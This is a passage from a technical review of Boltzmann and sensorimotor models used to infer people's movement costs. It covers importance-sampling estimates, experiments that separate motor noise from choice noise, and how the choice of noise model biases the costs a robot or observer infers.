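The effective sample size equals N when all the importance weights are the same and approaches one when a single weight dominates. In the 140-dimensional example, 1,000 draws typically have an effective sample size of about two. A researcher should compute it for every cost function that remains plausible, because the posterior depends on comparing them, and a sampler that suits the best-fitting cost function may be poor for others.

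The effective sample size can be high even when the sampler has missed a valley. If half of Z comes from a gap that the sampler finds once in 1,000 draws, a set of 100 draws misses the gap 90% of the time. The 100 sampled trajectories may then all have equal weights, which gives an effective sample size of 100, even though Ẑ is half of Z. As with the quadratic approximation, running a planner from many starts can help find such a gap, and so can running chains from both sides of each obstacle.

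The researcher can also check the estimate by repeating it with larger samples. The average of log Ẑ over repeated runs can only rise toward log Z as N increases, so if it is still rising between 1,000 and 10,000 draws, it is still too low. The researcher should also repeat the whole inference with independent samples, as Bobu and colleagues did, and then with a different generator. If the inferred weights change with the generator even after correcting for each generator's density, at least one of the estimates is wrong. If they change only without the correction, the generator has been acting as the reference measure.

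Simulated data provide a second estimate of log Z. With exact draws from the Boltzmann model, the average of q(ξ)/exp(−βC(ξ)) is 1/Z, provided the model covers everywhere the sampler goes. By the same argument about logarithms, the negative log of this average overestimates log Z on average, while the ordinary estimate is too low. If the two agree to within 0.1 across repeated runs, there is little room for error. Exact draws are available for linear-quadratic problems, which can have as many joints and time steps as the real task. Human demonstrations can replace these draws only if people follow the Boltzmann model, which sampling cannot establish.

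## What measured human movement says about the source of variability

Testing whether human movements follow the Boltzmann model requires measuring people. Fixed motor noise should grow with the size of the motor command, while choice noise should shrink when errors carry larger penalties. Researchers have tested both predictions, but usually in separate experiments and on different parts of the body.

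### Scatter grows with the command

The simplest measurements come from isometric tasks, in which a person pushes against something that doesn't move, so the researcher doesn't have to account for inertia or a trajectory. *Sources of Signal-Dependent Noise During Isometric Force Production* (Jones, Hamilton and Wolpert, 2002) reports that the variability of the force from a muscle that extends the thumb increased linearly with the force. Hamilton, Jones and Wolpert (2004) describe the standard deviation of the force as a constant fraction of its mean. They trace the noise to the motor neurons that drive a muscle, which fire irregularly and become active in a fixed order as the force rises. Later modelers have questioned how much of the increase in variability these neurons explain.

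Fast movements show a similar pattern. Schmidt and colleagues reported in 1979 that the scatter of rapid aimed movements grew with their average speed.

Choice noise can explain this growth if people care about relative error. With a cost of k(F/F₀ − 1)²/2 for a force F and a target F₀, the Boltzmann model gives the force a standard deviation of F₀/√(βk), which also grows in proportion to the target. The direction of the scatter is harder to explain with relative error.

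Van Beers, Haggard and Wolpert examined the direction in which the endpoints of reaches scatter in *The role of execution noise in movement variability* (2004). People reached for visual targets without seeing their hand, under conditions designed to keep errors in locating the target and planning the movement small. In short reaches in 32 directions, endpoints varied up to twice as much for some directions as for others. A second experiment used four distances in a single direction. The longer reaches curved, and their endpoints scattered roughly along the last part of the path instead of along the straight line from start to finish. Errors in the planned distance would stretch the scatter along that straight line, whereas errors in the strength or timing of the muscle commands would stretch it along the hand's direction of travel. The best explanation combined noise that grows with the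 command, noise of constant size, and errors in the command's duration.

They conclude that execution noise accounts for at least a large proportion of movement variability in general. But the experiments were designed to suppress other sources of variability, so they are better evidence for the form of execution noise than for how much it contributes to variability in everyday reaching.

In *Posture dependent factors influence movement variability when reaching to nearby virtual objects*, people made nearly the same hand movements from two starting postures, but the orientation of their endpoint scatter differed between the two. Execution noise should produce this difference, because different postures require different muscle commands. But posture can also change the curvature of an effort cost, so this result alone does not rule out choice noise.

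### Higher stakes, steadier eyes

If the amount of noise in a given motor command were fixed, offering someone more money could not make the same movement more consistent. It might even make the movement less consistent, since people tend to move faster for a larger reward, and faster movements need larger commands, which are noisier.

*Reward Pays the Cost of Noise Reduction in Motor and Cognitive Control* (Manohar, Chong et al., 2015) tested this with saccades in 39 healthy people. Before each trial, a recorded voice announced a maximum reward of 0, 10 or 50 pence. A distractor disc then lit up, followed shortly by a target disc, and people earned more the sooner they looked at the target. Each person did 72 trials at each reward level. Between the lowest and highest rewards, the average peak speed of the saccades rose from 452 to 474 degrees per second, while their endpoints became less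 variable (p = 0.027). People also reacted sooner and looked at the distractor less often.

The effect reappeared in a simpler task. In *Motivation dynamically increases noise resistance by internal feedback during movement*, Manohar, Muhammed and colleagues (2019) had 21 people look at targets 4, 8 or 12 degrees to the left or right, with the same three rewards in random order. The scatter was largest for the farthest targets, as expected from signal-dependent noise. With higher rewards, the scatter fell slightly (p = 0.037) and eye speed again rose.

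These results are evidence against constant motor noise. They fit the Boltzmann model less well than they first appear to, because the reward depended on speed. In the 2019 task, a saccade counted as reaching the target once the gaze was within 3 degrees of the target's center. Landing half a degree off center therefore cost almost nothing, and raising the reward hardly changed the curvature of the cost around the target.

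The effect of reward size is also a problem for the simplest version of choice noise. If part of the penalty for an endpoint error is proportional to the money at stake, β is constant, and the overall effect is small, then raising the reward from 10 to 50 pence should reduce the scatter about four times as much as raising it from 0 to 10 pence. In 2019, Manohar and colleagues found a significant reduction between 0 and 10 pence (p = 0.013) but no significant reduction between 10 and 50. This is not decisive, since people may not value 50 pence five times as much as 10, and the study could have missed a real difference.

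*Dopamine promotes instrumental motivation, but reduces reward-related vigour* reports a later experiment with healthy older adults that separated performance-dependent rewards from guaranteed ones. Guaranteed rewards reduced the variability of saccade endpoints (p = 0.03), while performance-dependent rewards had no significant effect (p = 0.12). If the variability came from choice noise, the reverse would be expected, because a guaranteed reward cancels out of the Boltzmann probabilities. The result is equally hard to reconcile with the idea that people make the effort to be precise only when precision is rewarded. With both kinds of reward combined, reward had no significant effect on variability (p = 0.34), so the effect should not be assumed to be large or universal.

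### How reward could quiet a noisy body

The motor account can explain a reward effect if people are able to reduce their own noise but find it costly. Manohar and colleagues worked this out in 2015 by giving the planner two commands, a force u_F and a precision u_P. The scatter is σu_F/u_P, and the planner maximizes

reward × discount for delay × chance of hitting the target − u_F² − u_P².

Greater force gets the eye to the target sooner but adds scatter, which greater precision (u_P) can offset. A larger reward can justify more force and more precision, so movements can become both faster and more accurate. Without u_P, faster movements would be less accurate.

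This model fitted the 2015 data better than versions in which only force or only precision could change with reward. But it also predicts that a person who strongly dislikes delay may put most of the extra effort into speed and become more variable as the reward grows. Average scatter alone therefore can't refute the model, because its discount rate and noise cost can be set to fit either an increase or a decrease.

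The 2015 study also compared 19 people with Parkinson's disease with 22 people of similar age. Reward changed the patients' speed, reaction times and errors less than the comparison group's. In the model, this difference corresponded to a higher penalty for controlling noise (p = 0.034). The corresponding difference for endpoint variability was only a trend (p = 0.077), so the evidence is weakest for the measure most relevant to this section.

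The saccades in the 2019 study lasted between 34 and 58 milliseconds on average, too short for a person to see an error and correct it. The brain can instead reduce noise by comparing its outgoing commands with the intended movement and adjusting them during the saccade. Manohar and colleagues looked for this correction in the correlation between the eye's position partway through the saccade and its final position.

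In a simple model where random errors accumulate without correction, the correlation between the error halfway through a movement and the final error is 0.71. If feedback removes 63% of any existing error over each half of the movement, the correlation drops to about 0.35. Reducing the noise shrinks the scatter but doesn't change the correlation in either case, while strengthening the feedback reduces both.

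In the recordings, reward did reduce the correlation between positions during the saccade and positions near its end. The researchers then fitted a model with three noise sources to the saccades toward the farthest targets:

| Maximum reward | Planning noise | Feedback gain (per second) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 pence | 5.4% | 57.5 |
| 10 pence | 4.9% | 62.5 |
| 50 pence | 4.6% | 73.3 |

Reward significantly reduced planning noise (p = 0.015) and increased how much of the noise people corrected through feedback (p = 0.033). It did not significantly change the other two noise sources, which act during the movement, so the muscles and their nerves seem to have been about as noisy as before.

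The drop in planning noise does not rule out choice noise. In this model, planning noise means that the intended endpoint varies slightly from one saccade to the next, already at the start of the movement. Either choosing the endpoint at random or misjudging the target's position would produce this variation.

*Reward-Dependent Selection of Feedback Gains Impacts Rapid Motor Decisions* tested whether reward changed how people corrected their reaches when their arms were pushed, and found that people also reached faster for larger rewards. *Effect of Extrinsic Reward on Motor Plasticity during Skill Learning* (2025) found that rewarding people while they learned a motor skill made the output from the motor cortex to the muscles less variable early in training. The study measured this output at rest, when people had no movement to choose, so a change in random choice probably doesn't explain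 the result.

Stiffer muscles are another possibility. Osu and colleagues (2004) explain that noise in motor commands passes through the muscles and limb mechanics before it becomes variability in movement. Tensing opposing muscles together stiffens a joint, so the same disturbance moves it less. This takes energy, so people have a reason to do it only when accuracy matters. Electrodes over the muscles could show whether people tense them when the stakes rise.

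People may also vary their movements on purpose. In 2015, Pekny, Izawa and Shadmehr studied how reward affects the variability of reaching. *Exploration of sensory-motor tradeoff behavior in Parkinson's disease* describes earlier reaching work in which healthy people varied their movements more after an unrewarded attempt, while people with Parkinson's disease showed less of this exploration. *Failure induces task-irrelevant exploration during a stencil task* defines exploration as the variability that failure adds to ordinary sensorimotor noise, and attributes it to people trying to do better next time.

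Exploration is a form of variability in choice, but the Boltzmann model with a constant β does not predict it. In that model, a failed attempt changes the distribution of the next movement only if the person learned something about the costs. Exploration can also be mistaken for an effect of stakes. If an experimenter runs all the well-paid trials in one block and all the unpaid ones in another, people may explore more in the unpaid block because they keep receiving nothing. Both saccade experiments largely prevented this problem by mixing the reward levels within blocks.

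### Aiming with one's own noise in mind

The motor account assumes that people allow for their own imprecision when they plan a movement. Trommershäuser, Maloney and Landy tested this in 2003 by having people point quickly at a target that earned points, next to a penalty region that deducted them. The less steady a person's hand, the farther from the penalty region they should aim.

A one-dimensional version shows how far. Suppose a hit within 10 mm of the center earns 1 point, landing farther to the left loses 5 points, and landing farther to the right earns nothing. For Gaussian scatter with standard deviation σ, in millimeters, the best aim point is

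σ² × log(6) / 20

to the right of the center. A person with a scatter of 4 mm should aim 1.4 mm to the right, and a person with a scatter of 8 mm should aim 5.7 mm to the right. For the second person, the shift raises the average score from 0.26 to 0.56 points. Doubling the scatter calls for four times the shift, so the experiment tests whether people know how variable they are as well as whether they avoid penalties.

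According to *Toward a common theory for learning from reward, affect, and motivation*, participants in such experiments aimed at points that would maximize their earnings given their own variability. This result is difficult to explain with a softmax over landing points. Every point within the target earns the same score, so if other costs are equal, the softmax spreads hits evenly across the target instead of shifting them away from the side next to the penalty.

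A softmax over aim points can explain the shift if the value of each aim point includes the expected effect of motor noise. The pointing experiments are therefore evidence that people account for their motor noise, but they do not show whether people also choose the aim point somewhat randomly.

People don't always aim this well. Schach, Gottwald and Braun (2018), in *Quantifying Motor Task Performance by Bounded Rational Decision Theory*, cite work in which people didn't point optimally when the possible gains were markedly asymmetric, and work that found similar errors in whole-body movements. People may make these errors because they misjudge their own scatter or because they weigh losses differently from the experimenter. Either would shift the average aim point, whereas choice noise around the best aim point would mainly widen the spread.

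### Variability before the movement starts

Brain recordings show that some variability in movement arises before the movement begins, so it cannot all originate in the muscles. In 2006, Churchland, Afshar and Shenoy recorded from macaques preparing to reach. Two papers summarize the result differently. *Practice reduces task relevant variance modulation and forms nominal trajectory* attributes at least 30% of behavioral variability to preparatory activity in the dorsal premotor cortex, while *Neuromotor Noise, Error Tolerance and Velocity-Dependent Costs in Skilled Performance* puts the figure at half of the variability in reach speed.

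These recordings do not show why the preparation varied. A random choice among alternatives might have depended on their values, or the planning process might have been noisy. Only the first is choice noise in the Boltzmann sense. Identifying it would require showing that the preparatory variability changes with the values of the alternatives.

Schach and colleagues come closest to measuring the two parts of the variability separately in people. Ten participants used a robotic handle to reach for one of four overlapping targets, 15 cm away and about 6.5 mm apart. They had to start within 300 milliseconds of seeing the target, or within a shorter limit set for each person. The movement always lasted 300 milliseconds. To measure execution noise, the researchers also ran blocks with a single known target and up to a second to start.

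With the shorter limit, the average reaction time fell from 202 to 154 milliseconds and the endpoints scattered more (p = 0.0047). The hurried reaches were also about 4% faster at their peak, but they still scattered more when the researchers compared reaches with similar peak speeds. The extra scatter therefore came mostly from planning.

Schach and colleagues model this with a softmax over aim points followed by Gaussian execution noise. Less planning time means a lower β. Participants earned more than 90% of the best score such a planner could achieve with their measured execution noise and the same amount of information processing. This is good support for a model that includes both accounts, and it fits the information-cost interpretation of β.

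However, the lost 48 milliseconds also gave people less time to see which target had lit up. If someone confused neighboring targets, their movements would scatter more even if they always chose the best aim point for the target they thought they saw. Repeating the experiment with targets that are equally close but easy to tell apart, for instance by color, would help separate the two explanations.

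Much of the variability in movement can come from sensory errors. In *A sensory source for motor variation*, primates followed a moving target with their eyes, and errors in estimating the target's motion accounted for nearly 92% of the variance in their eye movements. *The sources of variability in saccadic eye movements* (van Beers, 2007) concludes that sensory uncertainty, planning noise and execution noise all contribute to variability in saccades. In *Interacting noise sources shape patterns of arm movement variability in three-dimensional space*, the endpoints of reaches varied mostly in depth, where visual errors should be largest, and the scatter was not generally aligned with the direction of movement.

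This last result comes from a different task than the experiments in which execution noise explained the scatter, so the two don't necessarily conflict. Two-dimensional reaches reveal execution noise when conditions minimize planning errors, but reaching to targets in depth adds a large visual error. A noise model measured in one task should therefore be checked before it is used in another.

### Variation that does not affect the goal

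People vary more in ways that don't affect their goal, as Todorov and Jordan emphasized in 2002. Muscle recordings support this. Valero-Cuevas and colleagues (2009) recorded from all seven muscles of the index finger while people pressed with the fingertip. They found that the nervous system preferentially controlled the features of muscle activity that mattered for the task.

Both accounts predict this pattern, so the order of the movements may help more than their overall spread in telling the accounts apart. If each reach is an independent draw from the Boltzmann distribution, knowing one reach doesn't help predict the next. *Random walk of motor planning in task-irrelevant dimensions* (van Beers, Brenner and Smeets, 2013) instead describes planning that drifts from one movement to the next in directions that don't matter for the task.

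Suppose two people each make repeated reaches using two joints, and the combination of joint angles they use varies with a standard deviation of 5. The first person draws a new combination each time, so successive reaches differ by about 7. The second starts from the previous combination and changes it by about 1, so after 25 reaches they are typically 5 away from where they began. A plot of the final combinations might look alike for both people, but a plot in time order would show the difference.

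Drift is evidence that a person's movements are not independent draws, but their long-run distribution could still be Boltzmann, as it can be for the Markov chains used in sampling. When there is drift, researchers who treat a person's 50 demonstrations as 50 independent samples would overestimate how much they know about the costs. Other work on repeated movements has linked this kind of slow variation to motor learning, which would make it neither a random choice nor a fixed physical limit.

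### Left or right of an obstacle

The evidence that variability in movement comes from choice is clearest when the possible movements form separate groups, such as routes to the left and right of a laptop. Even then, a person with a noisy impression of the routes can appear to choose at random.

*Target Uncertainty During Motor Decision-Making* studied people who had to start reaching before they knew the final target. Their fingertip paths varied more than when they knew the target from the start. A *Corrigendum* adds that the endpoints also varied more, and attributes the differences between paths to competing action plans whose influence changed from trial to trial. Because the uncertainty came from the display, the experiment does not show that people choose randomly when they know both options.

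Route choice is a demanding test of the Boltzmann model because the same β has to explain both the choice of side and the variation among paths on each side. Suppose an experimenter charges people for path length, and going right costs 0.5 more than going left. If people go left three times out of four, β is log(3)/0.5, or about 2.2. Suppose also that the cost rises with the square of the distance from the best left-hand path, reaching an extra 0.5 at 5 cm. With the same β, the model predicts that paths on the left have a standard deviation of 3.4 cm.

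If the paths vary by only 1 cm, the model with one β is wrong because it predicts too wide a spread, and adding independent motor noise would widen it further. The model might need a lower β for choosing the side than for shaping the path, or people might penalize deviations more heavily than the experimenter does. If the paths vary by 4 cm, motor noise with a standard deviation of about 2.2 cm would account for the variability that choice noise doesn't, since the variances add.

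### Varying stakes and force separately

Isometric force separates the sources more cleanly because the experimenter can change the command while keeping everything else the same. People would press briefly on a fixed sensor, aiming for either 5 or 20 newtons (N). The screen would look identical in both cases, with the target in the center and errors shown on the same scale in newtons. People would lose money in proportion to the squared error in newtons, at either a low rate or four times that rate, and a cue before each press would show which rate applied.

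The table gives the predicted standard deviation of the force, in newtons. The predictions assume motor noise of 10% and choice noise that produces a spread of 0.5 N at the low stakes.

| Source of variability | 5 N, low stakes | 5 N, high stakes | 20 N, low stakes | 20 N, high stakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choice noise | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Fixed motor noise | 0.50 | 0.50 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
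| Both, independently | 0.71 | 0.56 | 2.06 | 2.02 |
| Motor noise that people can reduce at a cost | 0.50 | 0.35 | 1.00 | 0.71 |

The last row adapts the idea of a precision command to this task. If a precision p divides the noise by p and costs cp², and each unit of squared error costs s, the person minimizes

s(0.1F/p)² + cp².

At the best p, the variance is 0.1F√(c/s). Quadrupling the force doubles the standard deviation instead of quadrupling it, because the person puts more effort into precision for the harder press. Quadrupling the stakes halves the variance at either force.

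This gives a way to tell costly noise reduction from a mixture of choice noise and fixed motor noise, even though higher stakes reduce the scatter in both. In the mixture, higher stakes reduce the variance by about 0.19 N² at both forces. With costly noise reduction, they reduce it by 0.125 N² at 5 N and 0.5 N² at 20 N. If β rose with the stakes, the mixture would still predict equal reductions at both forces, as long as β did not also depend on the force.

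With 200 presses in each of the four conditions, the standard error of each variance would be about 10%, which is small enough to distinguish a halved variance at 20 N from the 4% reduction that the mixture predicts. The total of 800 presses is close to the 810 saccades that each person made in 2019.

The 2019 experiment varied both reward and target distance, but its payments mainly rewarded speed, and more distant targets are harder to see accurately. In its trajectories, reward reduced the variance near the end of the saccade for the farthest targets. Reward may therefore reduce noise more for larger motor commands, but the design can't distinguish this from better planning.

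The experimenter could also fix the duration of each press, so that people can't trade speed for accuracy, and subtract slow drift before calculating the variances. Hiding the force during the press and reporting scores only after each block would limit corrections and give people little reason to explore. Trials with a guaranteed bonus would show whether the promise of money steadies people even when the amount doesn't depend on their accuracy.

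People might care about relative error even when they are paid for absolute error, which would make choice noise grow with the force. The experimenter could check by asking them to choose between options that each combine an error with a payment, at 5 N and at 20 N. If they consistently accept a larger error at 20 N for the same payment, the choice-noise row of the table should use a different cost function. If they judge errors the same way at both forces but their presses still vary more at 20 N, something other than the value they place on accuracy must cause the growth.

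## How the noise model changes the costs that are inferred

Suppose a person whose motor commands have 10% noise makes many one-step reaches, some from 10 units away and some from 40. They care equally about accuracy and effort at both distances (q = r = 1). Their movements have standard deviations of about 0.5 and 2.0. An observer who believes that this spread comes from choice sets it equal to the Boltzmann model's prediction, which gives

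β(q + r) = 1 / (2 × variance).

For the short reaches this is 1/(2 × 0.25) = 2, and for the long ones it is 1/(2 × 4) = 0.125. The observer concludes that the person cares a sixteenth as much about long reaches as about short ones, or chooses a sixteenth as precisely, even though the person's costs and care in choosing were the same for both.

The problem doesn't show up in the average movements. The person covers 49.75% of the distance in both cases, so the observer infers almost exactly the right ratio of q to r each time. Pooling equal numbers of short and long reaches doesn't help much either. The pooled value of β(q + r) is 0.235, which predicts a standard deviation of 1.46 at every distance, almost three times too large for the short reaches and about a quarter too small for the long ones.

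Behavior identifies only the product of β and the costs, so the observer can attribute the whole 16-fold change to β and leave the costs unchanged. This is harmless if β only accounts for scatter, but it matters more if a robot uses β to decide how far to trust a demonstration. For the household robot that carried the cup, a low β was a sign that the list of features was incomplete. A designer could draw the same conclusion from this person's long reaches even if the list were complete.

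### Errors that β cannot absorb

Now suppose the person makes a single diagonal reach that starts 40 units behind the target and 10 units to one side of it. Separate commands control the two directions, each with 10% noise, and the person's costs are the same in both. Over many repetitions, the Boltzmann observer sees a spread of 2.0 forward and 0.5 sideways, and infers that sideways errors and effort matter 16 times as much as forward ones. Changing β cannot correct this mistake, because it rescales the costs in both directions equally. If a robot using these costs had time to correct only one of two equal errors, one forward and one sideways, it would correct the sideways one, although the person would have no preference.

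An observer can also infer the wrong costs from average movements. In the one-step reach, command noise has the same effect on the planner as an extra effort penalty of 0.01q. If q and r are both 1, an observer who ignores the noise overestimates r by 1%. But if r is 0.001, the observer infers 0.011, which is 11 times the true value, because the person avoids large commands mostly to avoid missing. Karg and colleagues note that even noise of constant size can affect average movements if the dynamics are nonlinear, as an arm's are.

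### Simulated reaches with known costs

Researchers know the true costs in a simulation, so they can measure the error in the costs an observer would infer. Schultheis and colleagues simulated a one-joint reach with a wide range of weights on final velocity, final force and effort. They generated 100 trajectories for each setting and estimated the weights from them. The table gives the root-mean-square error in the logarithm of the weights.

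| Noise that the observer assumes | Error |
|---|---|
| Signal-dependent noise, as in the simulation | 0.027 |
| Constant noise with the right average size | 0.702 |
| No signal-dependent noise | 1.766 |

If these are natural logarithms, the typical errors are about 3%, a factor of 2 and a factor of almost 6. If they are base-ten logarithms, the last two factors are about 5 and 58. The middle row makes constant noise look better than it would in practice, because Schultheis and colleagues calculated the average noise level from the true parameters, which are unknown for a real person. When they compared the predicted spreads directly, constant noise at this level still scattered the early part of the reach too widely.

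With the right noise model, ten times as many trajectories reduced the error about sixfold. Extra data would help less if the observer had the wrong noise model, because it removes random error but leaves the bias.

Both baselines are linear-quadratic-Gaussian models, not Boltzmann models, and their constant noise does not depend on the costs. The Boltzmann model also predicts scatter that doesn't grow with the command, but in that model the scatter is direct evidence about the costs. This could make the Boltzmann model's errors larger, as in the diagonal reach, but the experiment did not measure them.

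The simulated data also came from the signal-dependent model, and the observer knew the dynamics and noise levels and had to infer only the costs. That model was therefore almost certain to perform best, so the size of its advantage is more informative than the ranking. The gap suggests that ignoring how motor noise grows with the control signal can change inferred costs by a factor of two or more, if real people resemble the simulated ones.

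Schultheis and colleagues also tested their method on a model of saccades in which the only unknown was the weight on effort relative to missing the target. They tried 20 values of this weight with 100 repetitions each, and apart from a few outliers the estimates were very close to the true values. The estimates were also generally close on 2,000 randomly generated control problems. They made the comparison with constant noise only on the reaching task, so these other tests show that the method can recover costs, but not how much worse another noise model would do.

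### A monkey's reaches

Cameras usually record positions, so researchers have to work out velocities and forces. When Schultheis and colleagues gave their method only the positions from the simulated reach, the error in the inferred weights rose to 0.04 for effort, 0.11 for final velocity and 0.26 for final force. Simulations with those weights still matched the observed positions well. Schultheis and colleagues suspect that different weights can produce nearly the same path in this task, so a good fit to the path is weak evidence that the weights are right.

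This limits what we can learn from their one application to real movement. They fitted the model to published recordings of a rhesus monkey reaching from a central point to a target and holding its hand there for a reward. They used only the horizontal component of the rightward reaches, and treated velocity and acceleration as unknown. Reaches simulated with the fitted costs looked much like the recorded ones, and the method also estimated smooth velocities and accelerations.

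Schultheis and colleagues judged this match by eye. Nobody knows the monkey's true costs, and they don't report fitting a rival noise model to the same recordings. The application shows that the method works in practice on real data, but it gives no reason to prefer these costs to those a Boltzmann model would have inferred.

### A baseline that allows for choice noise

Straub, Koeppl and colleagues make a comparison closer to the one we need, because their baseline uses the causal-entropy policy. They simulated four tasks: reaching with a two-joint arm, walking to a target while sensing its distance and direction imprecisely, swinging up a pendulum, and moving a cart while balancing a pole on it. For each task they drew 100 sets of parameters and simulated 50 trajectories per set. The table gives the median error in the four unknowns as a fraction of the true value.

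| Simulated task | Sensory and motor noise modeled | Causal-entropy baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 0.11 | 0.93 |
| Walking to a target | 0.31 | 1.99 |
| Pendulum | 0.12 | 2.21 |
| Cart and pole | 0.41 | 3.82 |

These large differences make choice noise look worse for inferring costs than it is. Two of the four unknowns are noise levels, and Straub, Koeppl and colleagues report that the baseline estimated those least accurately in the reaching task. The errors for the two cost weights alone would be a better measure of how well it infers costs.

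The baseline also allows for motor noise as well as choice noise, because its likelihood multiplies the probability of each command by the probability of the next state given that command. But neither method was given the commands, and the baseline had to use estimates that would reproduce the recorded states if there were no noise. When the noise acts through the command, as in the walking task, these estimates include random slips as if they were deliberate, so the policy has to account for variation that came from the muscles. Giving the baseline the true commands should remove this problem, but Straub, Koeppl and colleagues report that its noise estimates for reaching remained poor.

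As in the earlier simulations, the data came from a planner with noisy senses and movements. A matching experiment would generate trajectories from a causal-entropy policy and measure how badly the sensorimotor method misjudged their costs. The method would probably do quite well in the one-step reach. For a person with choice noise and a spread of 0.5 at both distances, it would wrongly infer 10% motor noise on short reaches and 2.5% on long ones. But the inferred ratio of effort to accuracy would still be right to within about 1%, because the method infers that ratio mainly from the average movement.

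### Liking the light or needing it

Sensory noise can also cause a more serious error, in which the observer infers a desire the person doesn't have. Straub, Koeppl and colleagues study this with a simulated agent that has to reach a target in a room with a light on one side. The agent senses its own position with an error proportional to its horizontal distance from the light, so it makes sense for the agent to go toward the light first to locate itself, and then head for the target.

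An observer could also explain this detour by assuming that the agent likes the light. Straub, Koeppl and colleagues included a cost, weighted by c, for being far from the light, and simulated 100 trajectories of an agent with c = 0. Their method recovered c close to zero and approximately the right sensory noise. The causal-entropy baseline found the target but inferred that the agent wanted to be on the light side of the room. A robot that adopted those costs would make the same detour even if its sensors were accurate enough to make it unnecessary.

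The wider test, over 100 sets of parameters, was less one-sided. The two methods estimated c about equally well, and the baseline estimated the target's position more accurately, but it clearly failed to estimate the sensory noise. However, c was never zero in this test. It ranged from 0.01 to 1, so most of these agents did want to be near the light, and an observer who ignored their uncertainty would often be right about the motive. The single example shows that the misreading can happen, but the wider test gives little idea of how often it would.

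### Avoiding effort or expecting a short distance

An observer with the right noise model can still confuse a person's beliefs with their costs. In the single-response tasks that Straub, Niehues and colleagues study, a person who throws a bean bag short of a target might be saving effort, expecting the target to be closer, or trying not to overshoot.

Their formula for squared error plus squared effort shows why one condition can't separate effort from expectations. Let b be the weight on accuracy and 1 − b the weight on effort. If m is the distance the person perceives and μ₀ is the distance they expect, their intended response is

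a = constant × b × μ₀^w × m^(1−w),

where w is the share of influence that expectations have. It rises with the noise in the person's perception and falls with their uncertainty about where targets will be. The constant is the same for everyone with the same noise levels and the same uncertainty.

Suppose a person has b = 0.9 and expects targets at 1.5 m, and that perception and expectations have equal influence (w = 0.5). A second person who doesn't mind effort (b = 1) but expects targets at 1.215 m would respond identically, because 0.9 × √1.5 = √1.215. We cannot tell the two people apart, however many throws we record in this condition.

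Making the target easier to see would separate them. If the perceptual noise halves, w falls to 0.2, and the first person's responses become about 6% shorter than the second's. Straub, Niehues and colleagues simulated an experiment with these two noise levels and 45 trials at each. They could estimate both the effort weight and the expected distance with good precision, but could not separate the two with 90 trials at either level alone. The method assumes that expectations and costs stay the same when the target becomes clearer.

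The same formula has a second ambiguity, because the weight w depends only on the ratio of the person's uncertainty about the targets to their perceptual noise. Responses therefore constrain this ratio much better than either quantity alone. Straub, Niehues and colleagues fixed the perceptual noise at its true value in much of their testing. For a real person, a researcher would first measure it in a separate perception task.

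They then fitted seven cost functions to human data from three earlier experiments and showed the results for one participant from each. In the first experiment, people threw bean bags at targets 0.9 to 3.4 m away. The example participant threw too far for near targets and too short for far ones. In the model, this happened because the participant expected a distance close to the actual average of 2.15 m. A cost that treats overshooting and undershooting differently had a slight advantage.

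In the second experiment, people held down a button to set how far a simulated puck would slide. The example participant tended to stop the puck slightly short, but the data could not determine the expected distance or the best cost function. In the third, people produced forces between 10 and 160 newtons. The cost function that best fitted the example participant was absolute error plus squared effort. The expectations inferred for this participant varied greatly with the cost function, so a researcher who chose one for convenience could be confident but wrong about what the participant expected.

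All seven fits used the same kind of sensory and motor noise, so they compare cost functions but don't test whether choice noise would have fitted these people better. The usual Boltzmann model has no term for expectations, so it could only account for a tendency to respond short as a cost. If the fitted model is right about the bean-bag thrower, that explanation would be wrong in their case.

### When choice noise is the better assumption

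The movements discussed so far have a spread comparable to what motor noise could produce, but in many applications behavior varies more than motor noise can explain. The centers of two highway lanes might be 3.5 m apart, while a driver's position within a lane varies with a standard deviation of 0.25 m. Random steering errors would have to reach seven standard deviations to carry the car halfway to the next lane, so they cannot explain why the driver sometimes changes lanes. When taxi drivers choose among roads, muscle noise hardly matters.

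We can estimate how far apart two options must be before an observer can ignore motor noise. Suppose a person always aims for the better of two buttons, and an observer records which button each press lands closer to. The table shows the cost difference, multiplied by β, that a Boltzmann observer would infer.

| Distance between buttons, in standard deviations of the hand | Presses closer to the wrong button | Inferred β × cost difference |
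|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16% | 1.7 |
| 4 | 2.3% | 3.8 |
| 6 | 0.13% | 6.6 |

These values don't depend on how much better the first button is. When the buttons are close together, motor noise limits how strong a preference the observer can infer. At six standard deviations, the limit is so high that few experiments would reach it, and most of the wrong choices in a typical data set would have to have another cause. Routes 20 cm apart, traced by a hand that wobbles by 1.5 cm, are separated by about 13 standard deviations.

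A motor model can go badly wrong in such cases. Suppose a person passes an obstacle on the left half the time and on the right half the time. A model with a single planned path and Gaussian noise fits the recordings best when the plan is their average, which runs straight through the obstacle. The observer would then look for costs that make hitting the obstacle attractive. A Boltzmann model that covers both routes would correctly infer that the routes are about equally good. (A motor model with two plans and a noisy judgment between them could do the same.)

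Driving involves both choosing a route and controlling the car. Karg and colleagues cite earlier work that fitted a sensorimotor model to human driving, with two cost parameters and two noise parameters. Noise in sensing and steering may well affect how a driver holds a lane or follows a curve, but it has little effect on which road they take. A modeler could use choice noise for the route and motor noise for the steering, instead of using one β for both.

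A Boltzmann model fitted at one distance can accurately predict new reaches at that distance, whatever the source of the spread. It is also adequate for a robot that only needs the ratio of effort to accuracy, if the average movement determines that ratio and effort is not so small that noise dominates it. It is unreliable for comparing β across movements of different sizes, inferring relative weights from the spread in different directions, or transferring the inferred costs to a machine with different noise.

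### When the motor model is wrong

An observer who allows for motor noise but assumes the wrong amount can do as badly as one who ignores it. The person in the earlier example has 10% noise, an accuracy weight of 1 and an effort weight of 0.001. If the observer assumes 5% noise and looks at the average movement, they infer an effort weight of 0.0085, more than eight times too high. If they assume 15%, the person's reaches go farther than any effort cost could explain, and the best estimate is zero. Estimating the noise from the spread of the movements would fix both errors, as long as the spread comes from motor noise.

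Errors in the observer's model of the dynamics also cause errors in the inferred costs. Suppose a person is holding something heavy, so that a command u moves the hand by only 0.9u, and the observer doesn't know this. With q = r = 1 and no noise, the person covers 45% of the distance instead of 50%. The observer therefore infers an effort weight of 1.23 instead of 1, so a 10% error in the dynamics causes a 23% error in the effort weight.

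A Boltzmann model with the same effort term would make the same mistake. But a Boltzmann model can also use costs that depend only on the recorded path, such as its length or its distance from a laptop, in which case it needs no model of the arm. When the dynamics are completely unknown, Straub, Koeppl and colleagues recommend a method that doesn't model them.

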